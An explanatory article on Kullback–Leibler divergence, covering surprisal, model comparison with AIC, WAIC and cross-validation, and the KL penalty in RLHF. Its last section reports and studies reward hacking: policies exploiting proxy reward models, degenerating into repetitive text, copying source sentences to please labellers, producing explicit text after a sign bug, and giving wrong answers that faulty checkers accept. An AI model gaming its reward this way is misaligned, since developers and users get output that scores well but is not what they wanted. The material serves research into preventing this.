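# Kullback–Leibler divergence: surprise, model mismatch and the KL penalty in RLHF

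## What does Kullback–Leibler divergence measure, and why does its direction matter?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is named after the American mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who brought it into statistics in 1951. Statisticians use it to compare models, and engineers use it to count the bits that a badly designed code wastes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments, developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near the one that training started from.

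The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) measures how much more surprised someone is, on average, if they expect outcomes to follow the distribution Q when they actually follow P, than if they had expected P. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

### From surprisal to divergence

If a forecaster gives an outcome probability q, the surprisal of that outcome is −ln q. Surprisal is zero for an outcome the forecaster was sure of, 0.69 for a one-in-two outcome and 4.61 for a one-in-a-hundred outcome, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The definition uses a logarithm so that the surprisals of independent events add when their probabilities multiply. The base of the logarithm sets the unit, which by convention is nats for natural logarithms and bits for base 2 (Verdú, 2024, *Relative information spectra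 with applications to statistical inference*). One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of outcomes from P for someone who expects P:

H(P) = −Σ P ln P

McElreath (2015), in the Bayesian statistics textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, uses weather to illustrate the scale of entropy. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, the entropy of rain or shine is about 0.61 nats. In Abu Dhabi, where McElreath puts the chance of rain at 1%, it is about 0.06 nats, because the weather there is rarely surprising. Entropy is the lowest average surprise a forecaster can achieve, even one who knows the probabilities exactly.

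Now let the forecaster be wrong. Outcomes still come from P, so P still supplies the weights in the average, but the forecaster's surprise at each outcome depends on Q. The result is the cross-entropy, −Σ P ln Q. Subtract the entropy, which the forecaster would have paid anyway, and what remains is the divergence:

D(P‖Q) = −Σ P ln Q − (−Σ P ln P) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

KL divergence is the expected surprise under a forecast minus the expected surprise under a correct forecast. People often describe it as just "expected surprise", which is wrong and causes trouble. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*, a popular explainer, uses "Expected Surprise" as its first heading, though the formula under it is correctly a difference between two expected surprises. If a forecaster gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, every toss has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, the highest average possible for a correct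 forecast of a two-way outcome, but the divergence is zero because the forecast is correct. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time and a forecaster gives heads 95%, the average surprisal is only 0.08 nats, but 0.025 of that is divergence because the forecast is wrong.

Why can the divergence never be negative? Some of its terms can be, since Q will give certain outcomes more probability than P does. The course notes *Divergence and Deviance* (2025) settle the matter with Jensen's inequality. The curve of −ln bends upwards, so the average of −ln over several values is at least −ln of their average. Apply this to the ratios Q/P, averaging with weights P:

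D(P‖Q) = Σ P · (−ln(Q/P)) ≥ −ln(Σ P · Q/P) = −ln(Σ Q) = −ln 1 = 0

Because the curve has no straight stretches, equality holds only if the ratio Q/P is the same for every outcome. Since P and Q both sum to 1, that ratio must be 1, so the two distributions are identical. A wrong forecast may do better than the right one on a given day, but not on average.

### Evidence per observation

Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalised Shannon's definition in *On information and sufficiency*. According to Verdú, they saw that the quantity could matter for statistical inference, beyond Shannon's problems of compressing and transmitting data. They were interested in discrimination, and wrote that, for a statistician, how much two populations differ depends on how hard it is to tell them apart with the best test.

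Suppose P and Q are rival hypotheses about where some data come from. Observing x shifts the log odds towards P by ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is negative if x is more likely under Q. If P is true, the average shift is Σ P ln(P/Q), which is D(P‖Q). So the divergence is also the average information each observation provides for distinguishing P from Q when P is true.

McElreath has a small example that shows how slowly such evidence can build up. The true chances of rain and shine are P = (0.3, 0.7), and the forecast is Q = (0.25, 0.75). A rainy day moves the log odds towards P by ln(0.3/0.25) = 0.182. A dry day moves them back by 0.069. Weighted by how often each happens, that comes to

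0.3 × 0.182 − 0.7 × 0.069 ≈ 0.0064 nats per day.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. If we start from even odds and treat the days as independent, the expected log odds in favour of P reach this level after about 470 days. The accumulated evidence then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 nats, so in roughly one run out of nine the record will still favour the wrong forecast.

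*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* uses a casino to explain KL divergence as the rate at which a gambler's money can grow. If a casino believes Q and pays fair odds on that belief, it returns four times the stake for rain and 1.33 times for a dry day. A gambler who knows P gets the fastest long-run growth by betting everything each day, 30% on rain and 70% on dry. This multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 on a rainy day and 0.93 on a dry day. The logarithm of wealth grows by D(P‖Q) per day on average, which is the same 0.0064 as before. At that rate, the money doubles in about 108 days.

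Kullback and Leibler's other result concerns what happens to this evidence when somebody summarises the data. No statistical operation can increase it, they proved, and an operation preserves it only if the summary is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the data that bears on which hypothesis is true. They closed with an example that the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014) reproduces. An observation falls into one of four categories. Hypothesis P gives each category probability 0.25, and hypothesis Q gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With the full data, D(P‖Q) is 0.239 nats. Now suppose that a clerk reports only which of two groups the observation fell into:

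- Categories 1 and 2 against 3 and 4: 0.223 nats survive.
- Category 1 against all the rest: 0.131.
- Categories 1 and 3 against 2 and 4: 0.020, so more than nine tenths of the evidence has gone.

A clerk who merged only categories 3 and 4, leaving three groups, would lose no evidence about whether the data came from P or Q. Each of those two categories is 2.5 times as likely under P as under Q, so knowing which of them occurred adds no evidence for either distribution.

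The general proof uses the chain rule, which QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures*, a lecture for economists, lists as a basic property. The rule states that the divergence for the full data equals the divergence for the summary plus the average divergence between P's and Q's predictions for the data once the summary is known. That average cannot be negative, because no divergence is, so the divergence for the summary cannot exceed the divergence for the full data. The average is zero exactly when P and Q agree about everything the summary omits, which is what makes the summary sufficient.

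### Earth and Mars

In the rain example, the order of P and Q hardly matters because the two distributions are so close. D(Q‖P) is 0.0062 and D(P‖Q) is 0.0064. McElreath illustrates a larger difference with a contrived example of travel between Earth and Mars. Water covers about 70% of Earth and, on a generous count that includes ice, 1% of Mars. A traveller whose expectations come from one planet lands at a random spot on the other.

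| | Water term | Land term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects Earth, lands on Mars: D(Mars‖Earth) | 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.70) = −0.04 | 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.30) = 1.18 | 1.14 nats |
| Expects Mars, lands on Earth: D(Earth‖Mars) | 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.01) = 2.97 | 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.99) = −0.36 | 2.62 nats |

The difference comes from the water column. In both rows, the two probabilities of water differ by a factor of 70. On Mars, water comes up in only 1% of landings, so this mismatch gets a weight of 0.01. On Earth, it comes up in 70% of landings, and each time the surprisal is 4.61 nats for the traveller from Mars, who gave water a probability of 1%. The traveller from Earth usually finds dry land on Mars. They gave that a probability of 30%, so the surprisal is only 1.20 nats.

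D(Earth‖Mars) grows as the Martian forecast becomes more confident that there is no water. If the forecast gives water a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the divergence rises to 4.2 nats, and each further factor of ten adds another 1.6. At exactly zero the divergence is infinite, because Q assigns zero probability to something that can happen under P, however rarely, and a single occurrence would prove Q wrong. The reverse divergence stays finite when the zero is in the Martian distribution. If Mars had no water at all, D(Mars‖Earth) would be only 1.20 nats, because an outcome that never occurs adds nothing to the average.

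McElreath concludes from this that approximating an unknown truth with a high-entropy distribution reduces the error. The advice is sound as protection against the worst case but a little too strong as a general rule. An even forecast over n outcomes never has a divergence above ln n, which is 0.69 nats for two outcomes, whereas the divergence of a 1% water forecast can reach 4.61 nats. But for the real Mars, an even forecast has a divergence of 0.64 nats, while a well-informed forecast of 2% water has a divergence of 0.003.

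KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on direction and fails the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For forecasts of a 30%, 25% and 20% chance of rain, the divergence is 0.0064 from the first to the second and 0.0074 from the second to the third, a total of 0.0138. The divergence directly from the first to the third is 0.0282, about twice as much. A reader's comment under *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* explains that the divergence behaves like the square of a distance. Doubling a small gap roughly quadruples the divergence, so a series of small steps can end much further away than the sum of their divergences suggests. This is a problem for AI training that proceeds in rounds.

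Some alternatives are symmetric. Kullback and Leibler worked with the sum of the two directions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which QuantEcon also covers, compares P and Q each with their average. It never exceeds ln 2, and its square root is a true distance. But when two distributions barely overlap, it stays just under ln 2 and hardly changes as they move further apart, so it is a poor guide for training a model that starts far from its target. A symmetric measure also gives the two travellers the same value, even though their situations differ.

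### Fitting one curve to two peaks

Direction has its most visible effect when someone fits a model that is too simple for its target. Let the data have two equally common clusters, each a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one centred on −3 and the other on 3. The model is a single bell curve with adjustable centre and width. Here are two candidates, with the divergence in nats each way:

| Model | D(data‖model) | D(model‖data) |
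|---|---|---|
| Broad curve over both peaks (centre 0, standard deviation 3.16) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve on the right-hand peak (centre 3, standard deviation 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Minimising D(data‖model) selects the broad curve. Half of the data come from the left-hand peak, and a model centred on the right-hand peak gives them almost no probability, so its surprisal is enormous half of the time. In this direction, the best single bell curve always has the same mean and variance as the data. *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, warns that matching the mean of a two-peaked distribution centres the fit on implausible values. The broad curve is highest at zero, where its density is about 28 times that of the data.

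Minimising D(model‖data) reverses the preference because the average is now over outcomes generated by the model. Placing probability in the empty middle greatly increases the divergence, while missing a peak adds nothing directly because the model never generates anything there. The University of Edinburgh notes describe the usual result as a curve that finds one peak and covers as much of it as it can without spreading into improbable regions.

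*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, gives an exact version of this for a target made of non-overlapping components. If the model can reproduce any one component but no mixture of them, choosing a component of weight w gives D(model‖data) = −ln w, which is smallest for the heaviest component. For two equal peaks, this is ln 2, the 0.69 in the table. For a component with 90% of the weight, it is 0.11, whether the remaining 10% is one peak or fifty. If the model fits the components imperfectly, the misfit adds to −ln w, so a lighter component that the model fits better can give a lower divergence.

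These are tendencies of restricted models, and they don't always hold. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) describes D(data‖model) as "typically" mode-covering and D(model‖data) as "often" mode-seeking when the model family is not expressive enough, where a mode is a peak. A model flexible enough to match both of the data's peaks exactly would bring both divergences to zero with the same fit. If the peaks are close enough together, even a single bell curve will span them when either divergence is minimised.

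The choice of direction often depends on what is known about the target distribution. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that minimising D(data‖model) requires samples from the target, while minimising D(model‖data) requires a formula that can score any given point under the target. A scientist with measurements of the world has plenty of samples but no formula for the distribution behind them, and so has to use D(data‖model). A physicist who can compute the energy of a molecule's configurations but has no sample of them would naturally use D(model‖data), which risks missing whole peaks. To address this, *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) reweights the model's own samples to approximate D(data‖model), the covering direction. The KL penalty in RLHF, D(model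 in training‖reference model), also averages over the model's own outputs.

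## How does it measure the mismatch between a model and the world?

Scientists almost never know the distribution their data come from, so they cannot calculate D(truth‖model). McElreath's chapter on overfitting (chapter 6 in the 2015 edition, chapter 7 in the 2020 one) explains how they can still estimate which of two models has the smaller divergence. The argument leads to the Akaike information criterion and its successors, which many scientists use to compare models.

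### Choosing a score

McElreath starts with a ten-day weather record of three wet days followed by seven dry ones. The town's forecaster gave a 100% chance of rain on each wet day and 60% on each dry day. A newcomer forecast certain sunshine throughout. The "hit rate", the average probability a forecaster gave to what happened, is 0.70 for the newcomer and 0.58 for the town's forecaster. It is a bad target because it rewards false confidence. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has an average hit rate of 0.58, and can raise it to 0.70 by saying 0% instead.

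McElreath instead uses the probability that each forecaster gave to the whole sequence. This is 1³ × 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016, for the town's forecaster and zero for the newcomer. The logarithm of this probability, called the log score, is a sum with one term per day. It is the total surprisal with the sign reversed, so higher is better. No forecast has a better expected log score than the true probabilities, because the divergence is never negative.

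### The unknown entropy cancels

D(truth‖model) is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the truth. Nobody knows that entropy, but it is the same for every model. When we subtract one model's divergence from another's, it disappears:

D(P‖R) − D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln Q − Σ P ln R

In the rain example, the truth is P = (0.3, 0.7) and the model is Q = (0.25, 0.75). A second model, R = (0.5, 0.5), is further from the truth. D(P‖Q) is 0.0064 nats, as before, and D(P‖R) is 0.0823 nats, a difference of 0.0759. The expected log scores, −0.61727 for Q and −0.69315 for R, differ by the same amount.

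Those averages are weighted by the true distribution P, but we can estimate them from data without knowing P. Each day's weather is a draw from P, so a model's average log score over many observed days approximates its expected log score. After 100 days, 30 of them wet, Q's total log score is −61.7 and R's is −69.3. Q is ahead by 7.6 nats, and we can calculate this lead without knowing how far either model is from the truth.

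Statisticians often multiply the total log score by −2 and call the result the deviance, so lower is better. The factor remains for historical reasons. It turns the log score into squared error for a bell curve of known width, and it also suits an older significance test (Vehtari, 2020, *Cross-validation FAQ*). Current software usually reports plain log scores, and a difference of 4 in log score is a difference of 8 in deviance.

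### Why the fitted data flatter a complex model

All of this assumes that the scientist did not use the data to set the models' parameters, but scientists usually do.

McElreath illustrates the problem with the brain volumes and body masses of seven hominin species. A straight line accounts for 49% of the variation in brain volume, and each added polynomial term improves the fit. A sixth-degree polynomial, which has seven parameters for seven species, passes through every point, so it fits the chance variation in the sample as well as the pattern. It predicts a negative brain volume for a body mass of 58 kg.

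To measure the effect, McElreath simulated outcomes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, whose mean depended on two predictors with slopes of 0.15 and −0.4. The simplest of his five models had one parameter, a constant mean, and each of the others added one more predictor. The three-parameter model had exactly the right predictors, and the fourth and fifth parameters were useless. He fitted each model to a training sample, then calculated its deviance on that sample and on a fresh test sample of the same size. He repeated this 10,000 times for samples of 20 and again for samples of 100.

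Average deviance on the training samples fell as parameters were added, but on the test samples it was lowest for the three-parameter model and rose after that. *Ulysses’ Compass*, an online companion to the 2020 edition, repeats the simulation with 1,000 runs. At N = 20, the training deviance falls from 55.8 with one parameter to 51.2 with five.

At N = 20, the two-parameter model predicted worse than the one-parameter model, even though its extra predictor affects the outcome. A rough calculation shows why. If the predictor has a standard deviation of 1, knowing its slope exactly would lower the test deviance by about 20 × 0.15² = 0.45, but estimating the slope from 20 cases adds about 1. With 100 cases, knowing the slope would lower the deviance by 2.25 and estimating it still adds about 1, and the two-parameter model did predict better in the larger samples. Which model predicts best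 therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the truth.

### Where AIC's correction comes from

The average gap between test and training deviance in McElreath's simulation follows a simple pattern:

| Parameters | Gap at N = 20 | Gap at N = 100 | Twice the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 10 |

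We can derive the first row by hand. Suppose observations come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean μ, and the model estimates μ by the sample average m. Apart from a constant, the deviance is the sum of squared errors. The sample average minimises this sum on the N training observations, so the sum is smaller with m than with μ. The difference is N(m − μ)², which averages 1. On N new observations, the sum is larger with m than with μ, by the same amount on average. The average deviance is therefore 2 higher on new data than on training data. In a model with k parameters, each parameter contributes about 1 to both differences, so the gap is about 2k.

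The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds this correction to the training deviance:

AIC = training deviance + 2k

AIC therefore uses only the old data to estimate the deviance on new data. McElreath gives three conditions for relying on it. The priors (the model's assumptions about its parameters before fitting) must be flat, or the data must overwhelm them. The remaining uncertainty about the parameters must be roughly bell-shaped. And there must be many more observations than parameters.

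Vehtari adds that AIC assumes the model is true. In the example above, the model fixes the standard deviation at 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, then N(m − μ)² averages 4 and the gap is 8, but AIC would still add only 2.

### WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) drops the assumptions of flat priors and bell-shaped uncertainty. Fitting a Bayesian model produces a distribution of plausible parameter values, called the posterior. WAIC averages the probability of each observation over the posterior, takes the logarithm and adds up the results. It then subtracts a penalty, which is the variance of each observation's log-probability across the posterior, summed over all observations. The penalty is large when plausible parameter values give very different probabilities to the same observations. For a straight line that predicts braking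 distance from speed for 50 cars, *Ulysses' Compass* reports a log score of −206.6 and a penalty of 4.0. WAIC is −2 times the difference, or 421.4. AIC's penalty would have been 3, one for each parameter (intercept, slope and spread).

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same quantity more directly. It fits the model to all observations but one, records the log-probability of the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. Fitting the model N times is slow, so software usually fits it once and reweights the posterior to approximate leaving each observation out. The reweighting also produces a diagnostic number for each observation. If the number is above 0.7, the observation affects the fit too much for the shortcut to work, often because it is an outlier or the model is wrong. *loo-package*, the manual for the standard software by Gabry, Vehtari and colleagues, recommends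 this method over WAIC because it provides such diagnostics.

AIC, WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation all estimate how well a model will predict new data from the same source, on average. The difference between two models' scores therefore estimates the difference in their divergences from the truth, multiplied by N, or by 2N on the deviance scale. The three methods converge when there is plenty of data and the model is true and well-behaved. They differ in small samples and awkward models, where Vehtari prefers leave-one-out.

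### What a good score can miss

These criteria rank models but do not measure how far the best one is from the truth. For example, if a barometer predicts each day's weather perfectly, someone who reads it faces no uncertainty, so the entropy is zero. Against that standard, the models that give rain 25% and 50% have average divergences of 0.617 and 0.693 nats instead of 0.0064 and 0.0823. Their log scores and the gap between them are unchanged, so we can't tell from them that a much better forecast is possible.

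Comparing a model's score with a simple baseline can at least reveal a very bad model. Vehtari describes a user whose model of data with 22 categories had log scores of about −461 per observation. Giving each category equal probability scores −3.1, so there had to be an error in the code. After the user fixed it, the score was about −2.3.

The divergence is also an average, so rare outcomes have little weight in it. A model might be right about everyday events but give a one-in-10,000 disaster a probability of one in a million. Its divergence is 0.00036 nats, about an eighteenth of the divergence from forecasting a 25% chance of rain when the true chance is 30%. There is a 90% chance that the disaster never occurs in 1,000 observations, and if it doesn't, the mistaken model scores slightly better than the true probabilities. The log score also ignores the consequences of errors. McElreath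 treats those as a separate question, and Vehtari recommends adding a measure that suits the application. For a model of concrete strength, Vehtari and a colleague reported the size of error that 90% of predictions stayed within, which a bridge builder can use.

New data may also come from a different source. McElreath imagines a model that learns to predict height from weight in a poor town where most people are thin. In a rich town, the model would predict absurdly tall people, and WAIC would not reveal this in advance.

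A model that predicts better can still be misleading about cause and effect. The 2020 edition has an example with 100 simulated plants, in which a soil treatment helps growth by reducing fungus. In *Ulysses’ Compass*, a model with both treatment and fungus has a WAIC of 361, against 403 for a model with treatment alone (lower is better). But because the treatment works by reducing fungus, it appears to do nothing in the model that includes fungus. The model with treatment alone is the right one for deciding whether to treat the plants, despite its worse score.

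### When is a difference large enough?

McElreath's 2015 edition compares four models of the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. The best model, which uses both body mass and the share of the brain that is neocortex, beats the runner-up by 6.7 points of WAIC. A common formula converts this difference into a weight of 93%, which McElreath, following Akaike, interprets as the estimated probability that the model will predict best. But the standard error of the difference is 7.3, which is larger than the difference.

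This standard error is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' scores for each observation, multiplied by √N. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, recommend this paired calculation because both models are scored on the same data points. But Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, simulated many datasets from known truths and found that the estimate is unreliable when the models make very similar predictions, when outliers show that the models are wrong, or when there are few observations.

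Vehtari's rule of thumb is that a difference in log score below 4 is small, whatever its standard error. For larger differences, the standard error is fairly reliable if there are more than 100 observations and the model is not badly wrong.

McElreath is now a co-author of a book on the wider process of building and checking models, which Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) describe on its website, *Bayesian Workflow book*. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025), which contains the code for the book's section on model selection, reanalyses the primate milk data. With mildly sceptical priors, the best model beats the one with no predictors by 4.0 in log score, with a standard error of 2.4. Taken at face value, these figures give a 95% chance that it predicts better. Because the data cover only 17 species, Vehtari also doubles the standard error as a precaution,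 which lowers the chance to about 80%, and recommends collecting more data.

Vehtari generally advises scientists to avoid selecting a model where possible, and instead to build one rich model that includes every plausible predictor, give it sensible priors and check its predictions against the data. McElreath's simulations support this, because with a prior that held slopes close to zero, models with useless predictors did barely worse than the correct one, even at N = 20. Picking the top-scoring model from a large set is riskier, because its score is partly luck. *Bayesian Workflow* also emphasises experiments with simulated data, and *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a blog post about the book, suggests simulating data from one model and fitting another to it. The scientist then knows the true distribution and can calculate the divergence itself.

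### Pretraining a language model

The same cancellation applies to language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model reads a great deal of text and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. The loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next. Added up over a text, these surprisals give the surprisal of the whole text, so the expected loss is a cross-entropy:

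expected loss = entropy of the text + D(text‖model)

Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so any reduction in expected loss is an equal reduction in D(text‖model). If the loss on fresh text falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token passage falls by 50 nats. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing, so we can't tell from the loss how much divergence is left. The target is the distribution of the text, including its errors and falsehoods, so a model that matched it perfectly would repeat a common misconception as often as people write it.

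## What does the KL penalty do when language models are trained on human feedback?

RLHF adjusts a pretrained language model using people's judgments of its output. Developers sample several responses to each of many prompts and ask people to pick the best. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A fixed copy of the model it started from is called the reference policy.

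The reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward, which is the response quality the developers want. The reward model was trained on a limited set of examples, so it may give high scores to bad responses that look unlike any of them. Raising the score through such responses is called reward hacking. The KL penalty is meant to discourage this by subtracting more from the reward the further the policy moves from the reference.

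### The modified reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Instead of the reward model's score r, they maximised

R = r − β ln(π/ρ)

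where π is the probability that the policy gives the response and ρ is the probability that the reference gives it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the deduction is β times D(policy‖reference).

The logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 1%, that token adds 3.9β to the penalty. The usual way to estimate the KL divergence, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to sample tokens from the policy and look up their probabilities under the reference.

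Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety by penalizing a policy that gives the same few responses far more often than the reference model would. It keeps the policy's responses in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. It also helped define the style tasks, since the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

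Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. At each step, the controller computes (divergence − target)/target, limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the limited value. β therefore rises by up to 2% per step when the divergence is above the target and falls by up to 2% when it is below. The target was 6 nats for the descriptive style and 10 nats for the cheerful one. With 24 tokens per continuation, these targets average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Labellers preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's in 86% of descriptive and 88% of cheerful comparisons.

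Without the KL penalty, the model's text became incoherent. In one test by Ziegler and colleagues, the reward came from a classifier that rated how positive a text was. Both continuations they print for one passage include "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety also produced gibberish, so the model specifically needed an incentive to stay close to natural text.

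A coding mistake showed that natural text can still be terrible. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent output, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two errors presumably cancelled in the penalty, so training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward reversed, the policy soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep until training had finished, so they didn't stop it.

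The summarisation results are a milder example. With the penalty in place, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied sometimes, and the penalty is small for behaviour that this reference model often produces.

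### The best policy under the penalty

We can work out exactly which policy maximises the average reward minus the penalty. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π r − β Σ π ln(π/ρ) = −β Σ π ln(π / (ρ e^(r/β)))

The weights ρ e^(r/β) do not generally sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π* = ρ e^(r/β)/Z. The quantity to maximise becomes

β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

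Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an ordinary one with reward 0, a good one with reward 1, and an exploit that the reward model mistakenly scores at 5. The reference almost never gives the exploit. The best policy depends on β as follows:

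| | Reward | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 0 | 90% | 84% | 68% | 4% |
| Good response | 1 | 9.9% | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Exploit | 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% | 93% |
| D(policy‖reference), nats | | 0 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 6.21 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the odds of the exploit against the ordinary response by e⁵, or about 148. A policy that always gave the exploit would have a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Its penalty would be 6.9 at β = 1, which is more than the exploit's reward of 5, but only 3.5 at β = 0.5.

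If the exploit is worthless, the average true reward equals the probability of the good response. As β falls, it rises from 0.10 under the reference to 0.15 and then 0.20, but drops to 0.03 at β = 0.5. The average proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.10 to 4.69, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

The formula also implies that responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to training where a program checks the answers and sometimes accepts a wrong one. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time. A fifth of the accepted answers are wrong, and this fraction stays the same under the optimal policy for every β. The penalty only limits how often that policy gives accepted answers.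 As β approaches zero, accepted answers take up all the probability, so the probability of the wrong one rises from 5% to 20%.

Training does not always end at this optimum. Li and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps to train a tiny network on single-digit multiplication with a faulty checker. At the start, about 0.13 of the accepted answers were wrong. This share fell to 0.025 when the checker accepted each wrong answer for only one of the 64 questions, because training on the other 63 penalised that answer and all the questions shared the same parameters. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every question, the share ended at 0.16 on average, too close to the starting value to count as a change. At the next higher learning rate, it rose by 0.60.

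### Is the reference a prior or a stopgap?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In the example at β = 1, the prior odds are 900 to 1 in favour of the ordinary response over the exploit. The evidence multiplies the odds of the exploit by 148, which leaves odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of the ordinary response. Lowering β amounts to treating the reward as stronger evidence.

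On this view, the penalty matters even when the reward model is perfect, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and consider it a flaw in the objective. A model that gives only one response can no longer express uncertainty through the spread of its responses. On their reading, training can fail in two ways. The developers may choose a bad target distribution, or training may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen the second failure. They estimated the best policy's reward by reweighting samples from the reference model, and their trained policies fell well short of that estimate after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

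Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little help with choosing settings such as β. It also leaves open whether the reference model should serve as a prior at all. Some researchers see keeping the policy close to the reference as a stopgap that a better reward would make unnecessary. Someone who asks a question usually wants the best answer, and a developer who wants varied answers could reward variety directly. On this view, the penalty is useful mainly because it makes the policy change more slowly, which keeps it exploring and leaves time to update the reward model.

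Others doubt that the reward will ever be good enough. People may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a complicated claim is true, and a policy that optimises unreliable feedback will learn to exploit it. The reference model has learned a great deal of human knowledge from text, and if the policy stays near it, the reward model only has to be accurate on fairly ordinary text. The two sides disagree largely about how good feedback will become. Even if the penalty is only a stopgap, it should reduce reward hacking while the reward model is poor, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

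### Does the penalty reduce reward hacking?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model supplied the true reward and also labelled the data for training smaller proxy models. During reinforcement learning, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of D(policy‖reference), they found that the gold score followed

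gold score = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The curve peaks when ln d = a/b − 1.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect was like stopping early. At any given divergence, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score, but it did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version of itself, so the policy was somewhat restrained even without a KL penalty.

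They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Both the improvement and the later decline occurred at much smaller divergences than in reinforcement learning, so a KL limit that suits one method may be far too loose or too tight for another.

Experiments with more recent models gave a similar result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against one of these smaller judges, which scored responses without reasoning first. They tried β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every setting.

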